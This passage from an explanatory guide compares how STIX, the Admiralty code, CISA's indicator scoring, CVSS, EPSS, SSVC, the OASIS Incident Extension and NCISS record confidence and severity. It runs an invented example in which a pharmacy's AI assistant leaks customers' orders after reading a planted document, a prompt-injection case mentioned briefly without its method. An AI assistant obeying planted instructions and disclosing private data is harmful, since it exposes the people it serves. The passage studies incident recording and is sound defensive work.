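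Jason Keirstead, in *MISP Taxonomies* (2016), said that the only purpose of the wider range was to fit more scales than a simple 1 to 5. John Wunder of MITRE agreed that this was the easiest option, since each tool could keep its existing scale. But he worried that one tool might convert "high" to a large number and another might then display that number as "confirmed by other sources", even though no other source had confirmed anything. He also worried that tools would set the boundaries differently, so that "low" in one might become "none" in another.

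Jordan, also in *MISP Taxonomies* (2016), wanted the standard to prescribe the conversions, including one for the Admiralty code, so that everyone would convert the same way. This addressed Wunder's worry about boundaries but not his worry about meaning. Under the final tables, "high" becomes 85, which a tool that uses the Admiralty code displays as "confirmed by other sources".

Dave Cridland of the software company Surevine objected that the Admiralty code doesn't fit into one confidence score. The code can describe a plausible claim from an unreliable source or an unlikely claim from a reliable one. An analyst would look for corroboration of the first, but might ask the source of the second for more details. Cridland also doubted that the steps from 1 to 5 were evenly spaced. He added that even if someone found a conversion, nobody could recover the original letter and digit from the single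 number.

Keirstead replied that the discussion was only about the credibility of the information. He accepted that STIX data would need other measures, such as relevance, but thought the committee should deal with them one at a time.

In early 2017 Kelley wrote in *STIX Confidence proposal nearing completion* that the committee generally agreed on an optional confidence score from 0 to 100, with compulsory conversions to other scales. One conversion was for "Admiralty credibility", which is only the digit in the Admiralty system's letter-and-digit rating. Jordan's chart the next month left open whether a 6 on that scale should convert to 0 or to no value, and the committee eventually chose no value.

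Cridland's objection was sound, although the single number let tools with different scales exchange scores and let programs filter them. The committee put off the question of source reliability, and the confidence field still has no way to record it.

### Keeping the letter

If the object's creator is named, a reader can still use that name to judge the source. OASIS suggests that creators who want to stay anonymous use an anonymous Identity object, so that readers can learn to trust them without knowing who they are. But the pharmacy created the STIX object, so trusting its creator doesn't help a recipient judge the pharmacy's customer.

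Some tools therefore record source reliability separately. dogesec's *Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability*, a 2026 blog post, describes how this works in OpenCTI, another threat-intelligence platform. Users can grade the reliability of organisations, individuals, systems and reports. An exported report has a confidence score for the information and a custom field, "x_opencti_reliability", for the source's reliability, with a value such as "A - Completely reliable".

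OpenCTI's custom field keeps the two judgments apart, unlike MISP's 2016 proposal, which had only one confidence scale. However, other tools may not support the field. OASIS allows them to ignore an unfamiliar custom field or refuse the content, so the letter may be lost when the report leaves OpenCTI.

dogesec proposes a solution that doesn't depend on one vendor. STIX has reusable tags called marking definitions, which authors normally use to set rules for sharing information. dogesec has published one tag for each Admiralty letter and one for each digit. This needs only 12 tags, whereas a tag for every combination would need 36, and it lets readers search for the letter or the digit alone.

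The tags are useful only if other people adopt them, and a search for sources rated A or B would still leave out first-time sources such as the pharmacy's customer.

### Updating, withdrawing and disputing a claim

A confidence score should change when the evidence changes. In STIX, only an object's creator can change it, by publishing a new version with the same identifier and a later timestamp. Tools must treat the version with the latest timestamp as current. When the engineer finds the reply in the server log, the manager can publish a new version of the Incident object with a score of 95.

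OASIS advises recipients to discard old versions unless they might need to investigate the object's history. The pharmacy should probably keep its own old versions, because it needs them to check how accurate its early estimates were.

If a change would alter what an object means, OASIS recommends creating a new object with a new identifier. For example, if a bug in the lookup tool caused the leak, not a planted document, the manager should revoke the relationship that records prompt injection as the cause and create a new one for the bug. Revoking an object means that its creator no longer considers it valid. Revocation is permanent and covers every earlier version, and OASIS advises recipients to delete all versions where possible.

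Revoking a claim withdraws it, whereas a score of 10 leaves it in circulation with a warning that its creator thinks it is probably wrong. The revocation field is only true or false, so it doesn't record why the creator withdrew the claim. In one of OASIS's examples, a user retracts an object after receiving a lot of negative feedback about its quality.

Someone who republishes another creator's object with any change must give it a new identifier and becomes the creator of the new object. A company that receives an object with a confidence of 69 and passes it on with a confidence of 50 should therefore publish the new version under its own name and add a "derived-from" relationship that points to the original. Without that relationship, a recipient of both objects might think that two sources reported the same thing.

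People who disagree with an object but don't want to replace it can publish an Opinion object. An Opinion has one of five values, from "strongly-disagree" to "strongly-agree", and may include an explanation. In OASIS's example, an analyst strongly disagrees with a relationship involving PandaCat, an invented group. The analyst has watched PandaCat attack Spanish infrastructure for three years and doesn't believe it would change targets so drastically.

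An Opinion can refer to a single relationship, which is another reason to put doubtful claims in separate objects. A reader could agree that the pharmacy's assistant leaked the orders but disagree that a planted document was the cause. If the pharmacy had put both claims in one Incident object, the reader could only choose one value for the whole object and use the explanation to say which claim it referred to.

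OASIS admits that Opinions are subjective and leaves each sharing community to decide how to interpret them. One difficulty is that people may use them to grade usefulness. In OASIS's example, an operator gives an indicator one star, meaning "strongly disagree", because it produces a false alarm on the operator's own network, even though the indicator might still be correct and useful everywhere else.

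### How CISA scores shared indicators

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses Opinions on a large scale in Automated Indicator Sharing, its service for organisations to exchange indicators. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021) explains that a program checks each indicator and publishes CISA's opinion of it.

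The program runs the checks below in order and stops at the first one that applies. CISA uses the same method when it scores confidence in indicators it publishes itself. The table is for indicators that the submitter hasn't marked as harmless.

| Check | Grade | Confidence | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is on a list of known harmless items | Improbable | 10 | Strongly disagree |
| CISA has observed it, for example through a sensor | Confirmed | 90 | Strongly agree |
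| An analyst has already verified it | Probably true | 70 | Agree |
| Another source confirms it | Possibly true | 50 | Neutral |
| None of these | Doubtfully true | 30 | Disagree |

CISA based its grades on the Admiralty code's digits but has no equivalent of the code's letter for source reliability, because it deliberately ignores the submitter's reputation. The names can mislead readers who know the Admiralty code, because CISA grades information confirmed by another source only "possibly true" and reserves "confirmed" mostly for things it has observed itself.

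One advantage of this method is that anyone can look up what a score of 70 means. It is also consistent, since two indicators that pass the same check always get the same score; the officers in Samet's study were less consistent. Recipients can also compare CISA's opinion with the submitter's own confidence score and investigate when the two differ.

The bottom grade is harder to defend. CISA assigns it when it has no other information about an indicator, and describes the grade as "possibly malicious". But the program publishes the grade as "disagree", which OASIS defines as a belief that the information is inaccurate or incorrect. CISA's method has no equivalent of the Admiralty grade 6, which would leave the confidence field empty.

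CISA suggests that recipients can filter indicators by opinion or by confidence score. Suppose the pharmacy finds the planted document and is the first to submit its hash. The hash isn't on the harmless list, CISA hasn't observed it, no analyst has verified it and no other source has reported it, so CISA's program rates it "disagree". A company that accepts only indicators rated "neutral" or better won't see the warning, even if the pharmacy's investigation was thorough.

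## How the severity of a vulnerability is scored

The pharmacy can use a STIX confidence score to show other companies how sure it is of its report, but the score doesn't measure how much harm the underlying flaw could do. The most widely used measure of that harm is CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity scale. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council developed it, and FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams, now maintains it. FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, but according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), version 3 was still more common in 2025. Version 3.1 included a way to record confidence, which version 4.0 removed.

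The simplest example is an ordinary flaw that doesn't involve AI. Suppose the pharmacy's website shows the contents of each order on a page whose web address ends in the order number. The site doesn't check who is requesting the page, so anyone who changes the number can read another customer's order.

### Scoring the flaw in version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, defines eleven base metrics. Five describe how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. The other six describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the system that has the flaw (the vulnerable system) and in any other affected system (a subsequent system).

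| Base metric | Values, worst first | Order page |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network: anyone on the internet can reach it |
| Attack Complexity | Low, High | Low: there is no defence to get around |
| Attack Requirements | None, Present | None: it works under ordinary conditions |
| Privileges Required | None, Low, High | None: the page needs no login |
| User Interaction | None, Passive, Active | None: no customer has to do anything |
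| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High, Low, None | High: an attacker can read every order |
| Integrity, vulnerable system | High, Low, None | None: an attacker can't change orders |
| Availability, vulnerable system | High, Low, None | None: the site keeps running |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability, subsequent systems (three metrics) | High, Low, None | None for all three |

Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements are easy to confuse. Attack Complexity is high if the attacker has to defeat a security mechanism or obtain a secret. The number of attempts an attack takes doesn't affect it. If an attack works only sometimes because it depends on lucky timing, the scorer records that under Attack Requirements.

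Confidentiality is the hardest metric to score for the order page. FIRST reserves High for a total loss, or for a partial loss with a direct and serious impact. Low is for a limited loss, or one where the attacker can't control what information they get. High seems right because an attacker could work through the order numbers and collect every order, but a scorer who looked at only one order might choose Low.

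The scorer then writes the choices as a line of abbreviations called a vector. It starts with the CVSS version and lists all eleven metrics, separated by slashes. Each metric has a short code followed by the first letter of its value, so the order page's Network attack vector becomes "AV:N" and its High loss of confidentiality becomes "VC:H".

Anyone who publishes a CVSS score must publish the vector too, so that readers can see which choices produced the number.

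FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker is very capable, has perfect knowledge of the vulnerability, and knows the target's general configuration and default defences. If the flaw appears only in some configurations, the scorer assumes that the system is in one of them. The pharmacy therefore can't lower the base score just because few people know about the page. The scorer must also assume that the flaw exists, since none of the eleven metrics accounts for doubt about that.

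The pharmacy can use environmental metrics to adjust the score for its own circumstances. It can override a base metric, for example by changing Network to Adjacent if the page is on an isolated internal network. It can also rate how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to it, and record whether an attack could seriously injure someone. The only threat metric, exploit maturity, describes what is known about attacks on the flaw. Supplemental metrics, such as whether attackers can automate the attack, give context without changing the score.

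A calculator turns a vector into a number by first finding which of 270 sets of similar vectors the vector belongs to. It then looks up that set's score in a table and subtracts a little if the vector is less severe than the worst one in the set. FIRST defines the sets by six groupings of metrics. The order page is at the most severe level in four of these groupings, but two of those levels are defaults, used because nobody has entered an exploit maturity or said how much confidentiality matters to the pharmacy.

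A score of 9.0 or higher is rated Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium. Anything lower is Low, except a score of zero, which is rated None.

FIRST also wants publishers to label each score with the metric groups used to calculate it. CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, CVSS-BT adds the threat metric, CVSS-BE adds the environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE uses all three groups. Databases usually publish only CVSS-B scores and leave readers to add the threat and environmental metrics themselves.

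### The same flaw in version 3.1

CVSS version 3.1 uses a formula simple enough to work through by hand, which the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. Each rating has a fixed value. For confidentiality loss, for example, High is 0.56, Low is 0.22 and None is 0.

For the order page, the calculation has three steps:

- Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60, because confidentiality is the only loss.
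- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The four smaller numbers stand for a network attack, low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction.
- The base score is the sum, 7.48, which the formula rounds up to 7.5.

That puts the flaw in the High band. If the scorer had chosen Low for confidentiality, the score would have been 5.3, which is Medium.

### When confidence was part of severity

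In version 3.1, a scorer could then multiply the base score by the values of three optional "temporal" metrics. One was Report Confidence, which measured how sure people were that the vulnerability existed and how credible the technical details were. The table shows how it changes the order page's score if the scorer leaves the other two blank.

| Report Confidence | Meaning | Multiplier | Order page |
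|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Detailed reports exist, someone can reproduce the flaw, or the vendor has acknowledged it | 1.00 | 7.5 (High) |
| Reasonable | Significant details are public, but researchers aren't fully sure of the cause | 0.96 | 7.2 (High) |
| Unknown | There are reports of harm, but the cause is unknown or the reports conflict | 0.92 | 6.9 (Medium) |

So the order page could drop from High to Medium without any change in what an attacker could do with it. A reader who saw only the 6.9 couldn't tell why it was low. If the pharmacy had confirmed the flaw but nobody had written code to exploit it, a different multiplier, 0.91, would also have given 6.9 after rounding. In that case, someone would need to fix the page rather than check the report.

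The multiplier also lowered scores too little to be much of a warning. At the lowest confidence it was 0.92, so a flaw with a base score of 10.0 still scored 9.2, which is Critical. The multiplier was not the probability that a report was right, since a report with conflicting details about a flaw of unknown cause would not justify 92% confidence.

The CVSS version 3.1 specification said that a vulnerability is more urgent when people know for certain that it exists, and that the Report Confidence metric also indicated how much technical knowledge attackers had. These are sensible reasons to include the metric, but they concern urgency and likelihood. The harm from a successful attack doesn't depend on how confident people were in the report. If the scorer left the metric blank, the formula used 1.00, the same value as for a confirmed report, even if nobody had checked the report.

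Version 4.0 retired the Report Confidence metric. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains this only with the bracketed note "usually C", meaning that scorers usually chose Confirmed. Version 4.0 also retired a metric for the availability of a fix, which the guide notes was "usually O", for an official fix.

A metric that almost always has the same value does little to distinguish one vulnerability from another, which is a fair reason to remove it from a formula. It is a weaker reason to stop recording the information, because the exceptions are the reports that most need checking. Version 4.0 is clearer about what its score means, but an organisation that uses it has to record any doubts about a report separately.

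### Evidence still gets in through exploit maturity

Exploit maturity survived the change, and FIRST increased the effect of threat information on the score, partly to answer complaints that many base scores were too high. The metric has four values:

- Attacked means that someone has reported an attempted or successful attack, or that tools exist which make attacks easier.
- Proof-of-Concept means that code demonstrating the attack is public, with no known attacks or attack tools.
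- Unreported means that there is no known public code, attack or attack tool.
- Not Defined means that there is no reliable information, and it is the default.

FIRST treats Not Defined as Attacked when it calculates the score. If the pharmacy knows nothing about attacks on its order page, the flaw gets the same score as if attackers were already using it. The score can come down only when someone looks for evidence of attacks and finds none.

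This cautious rule gives organisations a reason to check whether a flaw is being attacked. But it makes a plain base score easy to misread, because a flaw gets the same score whether it is under attack or nobody has investigated it. Only the label CVSS-B shows that the score uses base metrics alone. Not Defined and Unreported can also be hard to tell apart, because someone who hasn't searched has "no knowledge" of any attacks either. FIRST therefore recommends using several sources of threat intelligence before choosing a value.

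Exploit maturity and Report Confidence depend on different evidence. The pharmacy's own engineer can reproduce the order-page flaw, which confirms that the flaw exists but doesn't show whether anyone has attacked it. FIRST says exploit maturity measures the likelihood of attack, so a CVSS-BT score combines some likelihood with severity. FIRST acknowledges this in its guide, saying that a full CVSS-BTE score can be "much closer to 'Risk'".

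*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 196 CVSS users. Only 55% used the optional scores at work, although 70% wanted to adjust base scores with at least one of them.

### Arithmetic on ranks

None, Low and High are ordinal values, which means they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Version 3.1 nevertheless gives them numbers and multiplies them. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2018 critique in which Spring and others objected that nobody had justified the formula empirically or theoretically.

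The numbers chosen for None, Low and High can change which of two flaws ranks higher. A second invented flaw is as easy to exploit as the one in the order page, but causes Low losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It scores 7.3 in version 3.1, just below the order page's 7.5. If FIRST had set Low at 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second flaw would have scored 7.6 and ranked higher. Both values keep Low between None and High, so the order of the levels alone doesn't determine which flaw to fix first.

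The group behind version 3.1 chose the formula's numbers by sorting real vulnerabilities into severity bands and then tuning the formula until its results matched. It accepted errors of up to 0.5, so by its own standard the two flaws, scored 7.5 and 7.3, are about equally severe. This is a reasonable defence of the formula, but it doesn't help much if a company sorts its repairs by score and treats the 7.5 as worse.

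Version 4.0 relies less on such numbers. FIRST asked experts to compare the 270 sets of vectors and ranked the sets using the Elo method, which rates chess players from the results of their games. The bigger the gap in Elo points between two sets, the more likely an expert is to judge the higher-rated set more severe. Five members of a group of more than 30 marked where the bands should begin and end, and FIRST averaged their answers.

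This is a better foundation because the order of the sets comes directly from expert judgment. The small adjustments within each set still use arithmetic, but FIRST tries to keep them smaller than the uncertainty in the ranking. The result is still essentially a rank, so a flaw that scores 8.0 is not twice as bad as one that scores 4.0, and the total of the scores on a server has no clear meaning.

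### EPSS and SSVC

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. Koscinski and colleagues explain that a machine-learning model recalculates this probability every day from information such as the vulnerability's age, mentions of it online and any public exploit code. In the terms used here, EPSS measures likelihood. It doesn't estimate the harm or take account of an organisation's defences.

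Some severe vulnerabilities are unlikely to attract attackers, while some moderate ones are actively exploited. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of roughly 132,000 vulnerabilities with CVSS scores, which rate severity, and 270,000 EPSS records, which estimate the likelihood of exploitation. The analysis found no clear correlation between CVSS and EPSS scores.

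Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS and two other systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months, and found very little agreement. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things. But they also criticised EPSS because fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA added them.

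Some researchers conclude that the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) fails to predict exploitation with high confidence. A company that waits for a score of 50% would miss most of the attacks they studied, but the probabilities could still be accurate. If EPSS gave 100 vulnerabilities a 5% chance each and attackers exploited five of them, the forecasts would be accurate, though none came close to 50%. A fair test would check how often attackers exploit the vulnerabilities at each level of probability.

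Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) doesn't produce a number at all. It is a decision tree, in which the answer to each question leads to the next question and finally to a recommended action. CISA's version has four questions:

- Is there a public demonstration of an attack, reliable evidence of real attacks, or neither?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software, or of its information?
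- Can attackers automate the attack?
- How badly could it affect essential work and people's well-being?

The recommendation is Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Track means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and Track* means also watching it more closely. Attend means fixing it sooner than normal and telling supervisors. Act means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

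For the order page, the answer to the automation question is "yes", because a short script could go through the order numbers. If someone published that script, the answer to the exploitation question would change from "none" to "public proof-of-concept", and the other three answers would stay the same. A reader who has the individual answers can see which one changed, although the final label combines them much as a score would.

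SSVC and CVSS also treat missing information in opposite ways. In CISA's SSVC tree, "none" means there is no evidence of attacks or of a public demonstration. Taken literally, that definition includes a flaw nobody has looked into, but CVSS 4.0 would treat the same flaw as already under attack.

### How far scorers agree

Wunder and colleagues tested how consistently people apply CVSS version 3.1. They split their 196 participants into two groups and asked each person to score four vulnerabilities from written descriptions. The participants had used CVSS for six and a half years on average.

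Participants in one study often disagreed on basic points. For a flaw in Google Chrome that malicious web content could trigger, about 70% called the attack vector Network and 30% called it Local. For a flaw that let an attacker store malicious code on a website, 58% said a user had to take part in the attack, and a statistical measure of agreement was close to zero. One participant compared asking ten people about Scope, a metric for whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component, to "10 coin tosses". Answers on Scope split about 60 to 40 for all five vulnerabilities in the study.

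Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, mixed with two new ones. This time, 68% of them put at least one of the repeated vulnerabilities in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 27 moved to a higher band and 24 to a lower one, so the participants hadn't simply become stricter or more lenient.

These figures probably exaggerate the usual disagreement. The researchers deliberately chose metrics that experienced scorers had called troublesome, and participants worked alone, whereas 55% said that colleagues always or often review their base scores. Version 4.0 has also changed two of the worst metrics. It replaces Scope with separate ratings for vulnerable and subsequent systems, and it splits user interaction into Passive, for someone who visits an infected page, and Active, for someone who clicks a malicious link.

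Better definitions help only if people read them. About 30% of the participants had never opened the CVSS documents. Those who used the documents while scoring did better, but years of experience made no difference. One participant thought a flaw deserved a low score and chose Physical as the attack vector to get one. As when someone lowers a severity score to allow for doubt, the reader sees a precise vector and can't tell that the scorer worked backwards from the score they wanted.

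Wunder and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Holm and Afridi (2015), 384 participants used version 2 of CVSS, and 38% of their ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports closer agreement. Eight people filled in version 4.0's base metrics for threats to an AI payment protocol, and any two of them put a threat in the same band about 92% of the time. However, the bands came from AIVSS, which combines CVSS with ratings of an AI agent's abilities, and the raters had practised on two examples.

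Published scores also differ. Hundreds of organisations can issue CVE identifiers, and many of them also score the vulnerabilities. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared these organisations' version 3.1 scores with the NVD's for 44,180 vulnerabilities. For 194 of the 266 organisations, the organisation and the NVD disagreed on at least one metric in at least half of the vulnerabilities it had scored.

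Organisations can also be inconsistent in their own scoring. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Microsoft in which vulnerabilities with identical descriptions were scored differently, some as Critical and others as Medium. Some of these inconsistencies are human error, but sometimes the different scores are correct, because a short description can leave out details that make one flaw worse than another. The differences have narrowed since 2025, but they still matter to anyone who trains a program to predict severity. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on one organisation's scores can lose up to 40% of its accuracy when predicting another's.

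## How the severity of an incident is recorded

Unlike a CVSS score, which describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, an incident report describes something that has happened, or seems to have happened. Its author therefore has to consider both the harm so far and the harm that could still follow.

At the pharmacy, four people's orders have leaked so far, and every customer could be exposed. The privacy officer needs to know the harm so far to decide whom to write to, while the engineer needs to know the possible harm to decide whether to switch the assistant off tonight.

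It is easy to confuse possible harm, which has not happened but could, with uncertain harm, which may already have happened. "Customer records may have leaked" could mean that there are unchecked signs of a leak, or that nothing has leaked yet but the flaw is still there. Someone should read the logs in the first case and repair the tool in the second.

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if harm has occurred, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the OECD's term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes a similar distinction, the "level of risk materialization", among its seven dimensions of a reporting system. A near miss, which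 causes no harm, might have caused enormous harm.

### No severity field in standard STIX

STIX 2.1 has a standard field for confidence but none for severity. OASIS reserves the name "severity" for future versions, so a company that adds its own severity field has to call it something else, and another company's program may not recognise the name.

The standard Incident object has only two fields of its own, a name and a description. OASIS calls it a stub and suggests adding anything else through an extension, a published set of extra fields and objects.

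A group of OASIS members has been drafting such an extension since 2022. This section describes the 8 July 2024 draft of OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* (2024). The extension still wasn't part of the standard in April 2025, when OASIS called the Incident object a stub in its draft corrections to STIX 2.1.

### What the extension adds

Anyone who uses the extension must fill in a field called "determination", which has five permitted values.

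| Determination | Meaning |
|---|---|
| suspected | Someone suspects an incident but has not confirmed it |
| confirmed | The incident caused at least some harm or violated a policy |
| blocked | Defences such as a spam filter prevented all or nearly all of the harm |
| failed-attempt | There was little or no harm, but not because of any defence |
| false-positive | The alert was false, and nobody needed to fix anything |

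OASIS advises authors to keep the value at "suspected" until they have a well-researched answer. The pharmacy's manager would start with "suspected", then change it to "confirmed" if the engineer finds the reply in the server log, or to "false-positive" if the log shows an ordinary answer about a parcel.

A separate field records whether the investigation is new, open or closed. If the pharmacy has deleted its logs and has nothing left to check, it could close the case while the leak is still only suspected.

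The author can also give the incident a "criticality" from 0 to 100, which is the extension's severity number. OASIS describes it only as "the criticality of the incident" and doesn't specify in the draft whether it should reflect the harm so far or the harm that could follow. One author might give the pharmacy's leak a 30 because it affected four people, and another might give it a 90 because the same flaw could expose everyone.

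Impact objects allow more detail. Each one describes a single kind of harm, in one of seven categories:

- loss of availability;
- loss of confidentiality;
- loss of integrity;
- financial loss;
- physical damage;
- harm outside the organisation, such as to public health;
- loss of traceability, which means that records no longer show who did what.

An Impact object can have its own criticality and confidence scores. The pharmacy could create one for the four leaked orders, a minor harm that almost certainly happened, with a confidence of 95 and a criticality of 40. It could create another for the theft of the whole customer database, a major harm that probably didn't happen, with a confidence of 10 and a criticality of 90.

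This is the best feature of the draft, but the Incident object still has only one criticality score, with no rule for calculating it from the impacts. A score of 40 would hide the possible disaster, 90 would make the incident look far worse than the evidence suggests, and an average of 65 would describe neither harm.

Harm that hasn't happened yet is harder to record. OASIS says an incident can include "actual or potential impacts", but an Impact object has no field for recording which kind it is. An author could link the impact to an Event object with the status "pending", which means the event is expected but hasn't started. Only the event would then show that the harm is potential, so a program that read only the impact would miss this.

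Impacts can also change over time. If the customer posts the screenshot online, the harm grows, and the pharmacy can end the first Impact object and link it to a more severe one that replaces it. OASIS provides this link to show changes in severity. If the pharmacy discovers that the product codes stand for HIV medicines, it should publish a corrected version of the existing object instead of replacing it, because the leak was that severe from the start.

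Under the draft, if an author doesn't say how many people an incident affected, readers should assume that the author isn't sharing the number. An author who means that nobody was affected has to enter 0.

### Where the extension mixes confidence and severity

The author can choose only one label, but more than one may fit, because "suspected" describes the author's confidence while "blocked" and "failed-attempt" describe the attack's outcome. Suppose the engineer finds a planted document that the assistant ignored. "Failed-attempt" fits because nothing leaked, and "confirmed" may also fit because planting the document broke the pharmacy's rules. If nobody is sure yet that the document was an attack, "suspected" fits as well.

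OASIS also tells authors to use "low-value" for a correct alert about something unimportant, but "low-value" isn't on the list of permitted values. This looks like a drafting mistake. An author might well choose "false-positive" for such an alert instead, which the instruction was meant to prevent.

The values for a loss of confidentiality have a similar problem.

| Loss type | Meaning |
|---|---|
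| none | An investigation found that this information was not compromised |
| suspected-loss | An attacker may have gained access, but nobody has confirmed it |
| contained | The information was exposed, but only where the organisation could contain it |
| confirmed-loss | An attacker has the information, and nobody knows whether they have misused it |
| exploited-loss | An attacker has misused the information |

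A change from "suspected-loss" to "confirmed-loss" means that the evidence has improved, while a change from "confirmed-loss" to "exploited-loss" usually means that the victims are worse off. A program that counts steps along the list would treat both changes alike.

The Impact object's confidence score makes "suspected-loss" harder to interpret. If the manager records this value with a confidence of 30, it could mean a 30% chance that the records leaked or a 30% chance that the suspicion is reasonable. It would be clearer to record the type of loss the manager suspects and use only the confidence score to express doubt.

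Integrity losses have values such as "potential-modification", for data that someone may have changed, and "partial-modification", for data that someone did change. The value "none" means that there is no evidence of any change. This is a weaker claim than "none" for confidentiality, which depends on an investigation. An author could truthfully write "none" for the integrity of the pharmacy's database before anyone had examined it.

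### The same number on different scales

OASIS provides tables for converting criticality scores to other scales. The table below shows how three scores would appear.

| Scale | 0 | 45 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five levels, False Positive to Extreme | False Positive | Moderate | Extreme |
| None, Minor, Major | None | Minor | Major |
| None, Minor, Major, Critical | None | Minor | Critical |
| None, Low, High, Extreme | None | High | Extreme |
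| VERIS | Insignificant | Distracting | Damaging or Catastrophic |
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

A criticality of 45 is therefore Moderate, Minor or High, depending on which table the recipient's tool uses. Someone who sorts incidents by label might deal with a High one the same day and leave a Minor one until the next week. The VERIS column has two labels for 90 because the draft puts 90 in both bands, which is probably another mistake.

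As with confidence scores, converting between numbers and labels can permanently raise a severity score. An author who chooses Moderate on the five-level scale sends a 40. A tool with the scale None, Low, High and Extreme displays 40 as High, and if it exports that label as a number, it sends 65. Another tool with the original five-level scale then displays the 65 as High.

The first row has a more basic problem, because "False Positive" isn't a level of severity. A score of 0 naturally means no harm, which is true of false alarms but also of many real attacks. Suppose a filter stops a malicious document before it reaches the pharmacy's store. The author chooses None on a scale that has that label, the tool sends 0, and the recipient sees "False Positive". The recipient might then ignore the attacker, or even relax the filter because it seems to raise false alarms.

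The determination field could correct this impression, since its value would be "blocked". But the record would then appear to contradict itself, and a program that read only the criticality score would still misinterpret the incident.

The label "False Positive" is already used outside the draft. MISP, the threat-sharing platform, has an incident object based on STIX and the extension. Its suggested values for criticality are Not Specified, False Positive, Low, Moderate, High and Extreme. The extension uses the same tables for task priority, so a task with a priority of 0 would also be labelled "False Positive".

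A simple fix would be to change the label to "None" and use the determination field to identify false alarms. Authors can already do this in their own records by choosing a scale that has "None" and always filling in both fields.

### A score from CISA's system

The US government has its own scoring system for incidents, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, the agency uses it to assess how severe an incident is for the whole country and how urgently to deal with it. The system covers private companies as well as government agencies, so it could apply to the pharmacy.

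CISA's analysts consider eight attributes of the incident. According to *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, a guide to how governments classify incidents, each attribute has a weight and each possible answer has a score. The analysts multiply the score for each attribute by that attribute's weight and add the results to get a total from 0 to 100. The total determines a priority level, and the lowest levels are called Baseline.

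Anyone can try the method with US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*. US-CERT, a government response team that is now part of CISA, warns that the demo's values are examples and differ from those the government uses. The weights and scores below are also invented, so the total shows how the arithmetic works, not what CISA would decide.

| Attribute | Pharmacy's answer | Score | Weight | Result |
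|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional Impact | The pharmacy is still running | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Information Impact | Private orders have leaked | 60 | 0.20 | 12 |
| Recoverability | Its own staff can repair the system | 20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Location of Observed Activity | A system that holds customer data | 50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Observed Activity | Someone obtained data | 60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Actor Characterization | Unknown | 40 | 0.10 | 4 |
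| Cross-Sector Dependency | Few other industries depend on it | 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Potential Impact | The whole customer base | 50 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 35 |

The total combines harm so far, possible harm, and facts that aren't harm, such as who the attacker was. If the pharmacy learned that a foreign government had planted the document, the score for the actor might rise from 40 to 100 and the total from 35 to 41, although the same four orders had leaked. Counting the actor is reasonable if the aim is to decide which incidents the government should handle first, because a foreign government may well attack again, but it makes the total a poor measure of what happened to the customers.

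Averaging also hides extreme answers. Even if the information impact scored the maximum of 100, these weights would give a total of only 43, because the pharmacy is still running and few other industries depend on it.

None of the eight attributes records how sure the reporter is. In the demo, an unanswered question counts as 0. If the manager left Information Impact blank because nobody had checked the screenshot, the total would fall from 35 to 23, and the incident would look less severe. US-CERT warns that the score isn't accurate until every question has an answer. In CVSS 4.0, by contrast, a blank for exploit maturity counts as the worst case.

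Victims can't know some attributes of an incident. For example, CISA doesn't expect agencies to describe the actor. This is sensible, but it means readers can't tell which parts of a total score came from the victim and which came from CISA's analysts.

CISA's guidelines call the result a "risk rating" in one place and discuss it under "severity" in another. The descriptions of the levels don't resolve this, because they make likelihood part of severity. Some levels are for incidents "likely to result in" harm to matters such as public health or national security, and a lower level is for incidents that "may impact" them. Such a scale has no clear place for an incident with a small chance of causing a catastrophe, or for one that will almost certainly cause minor trouble.

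The extension's Incident object is a good place for an NCISS total because it can include a list of scores from other systems, each with a name, a value and an optional description of the calculation. A reader who sees "NCISS: 35" at least knows where the number came from, but a reader who sees a criticality of 35 doesn't.

### How VERIS differs

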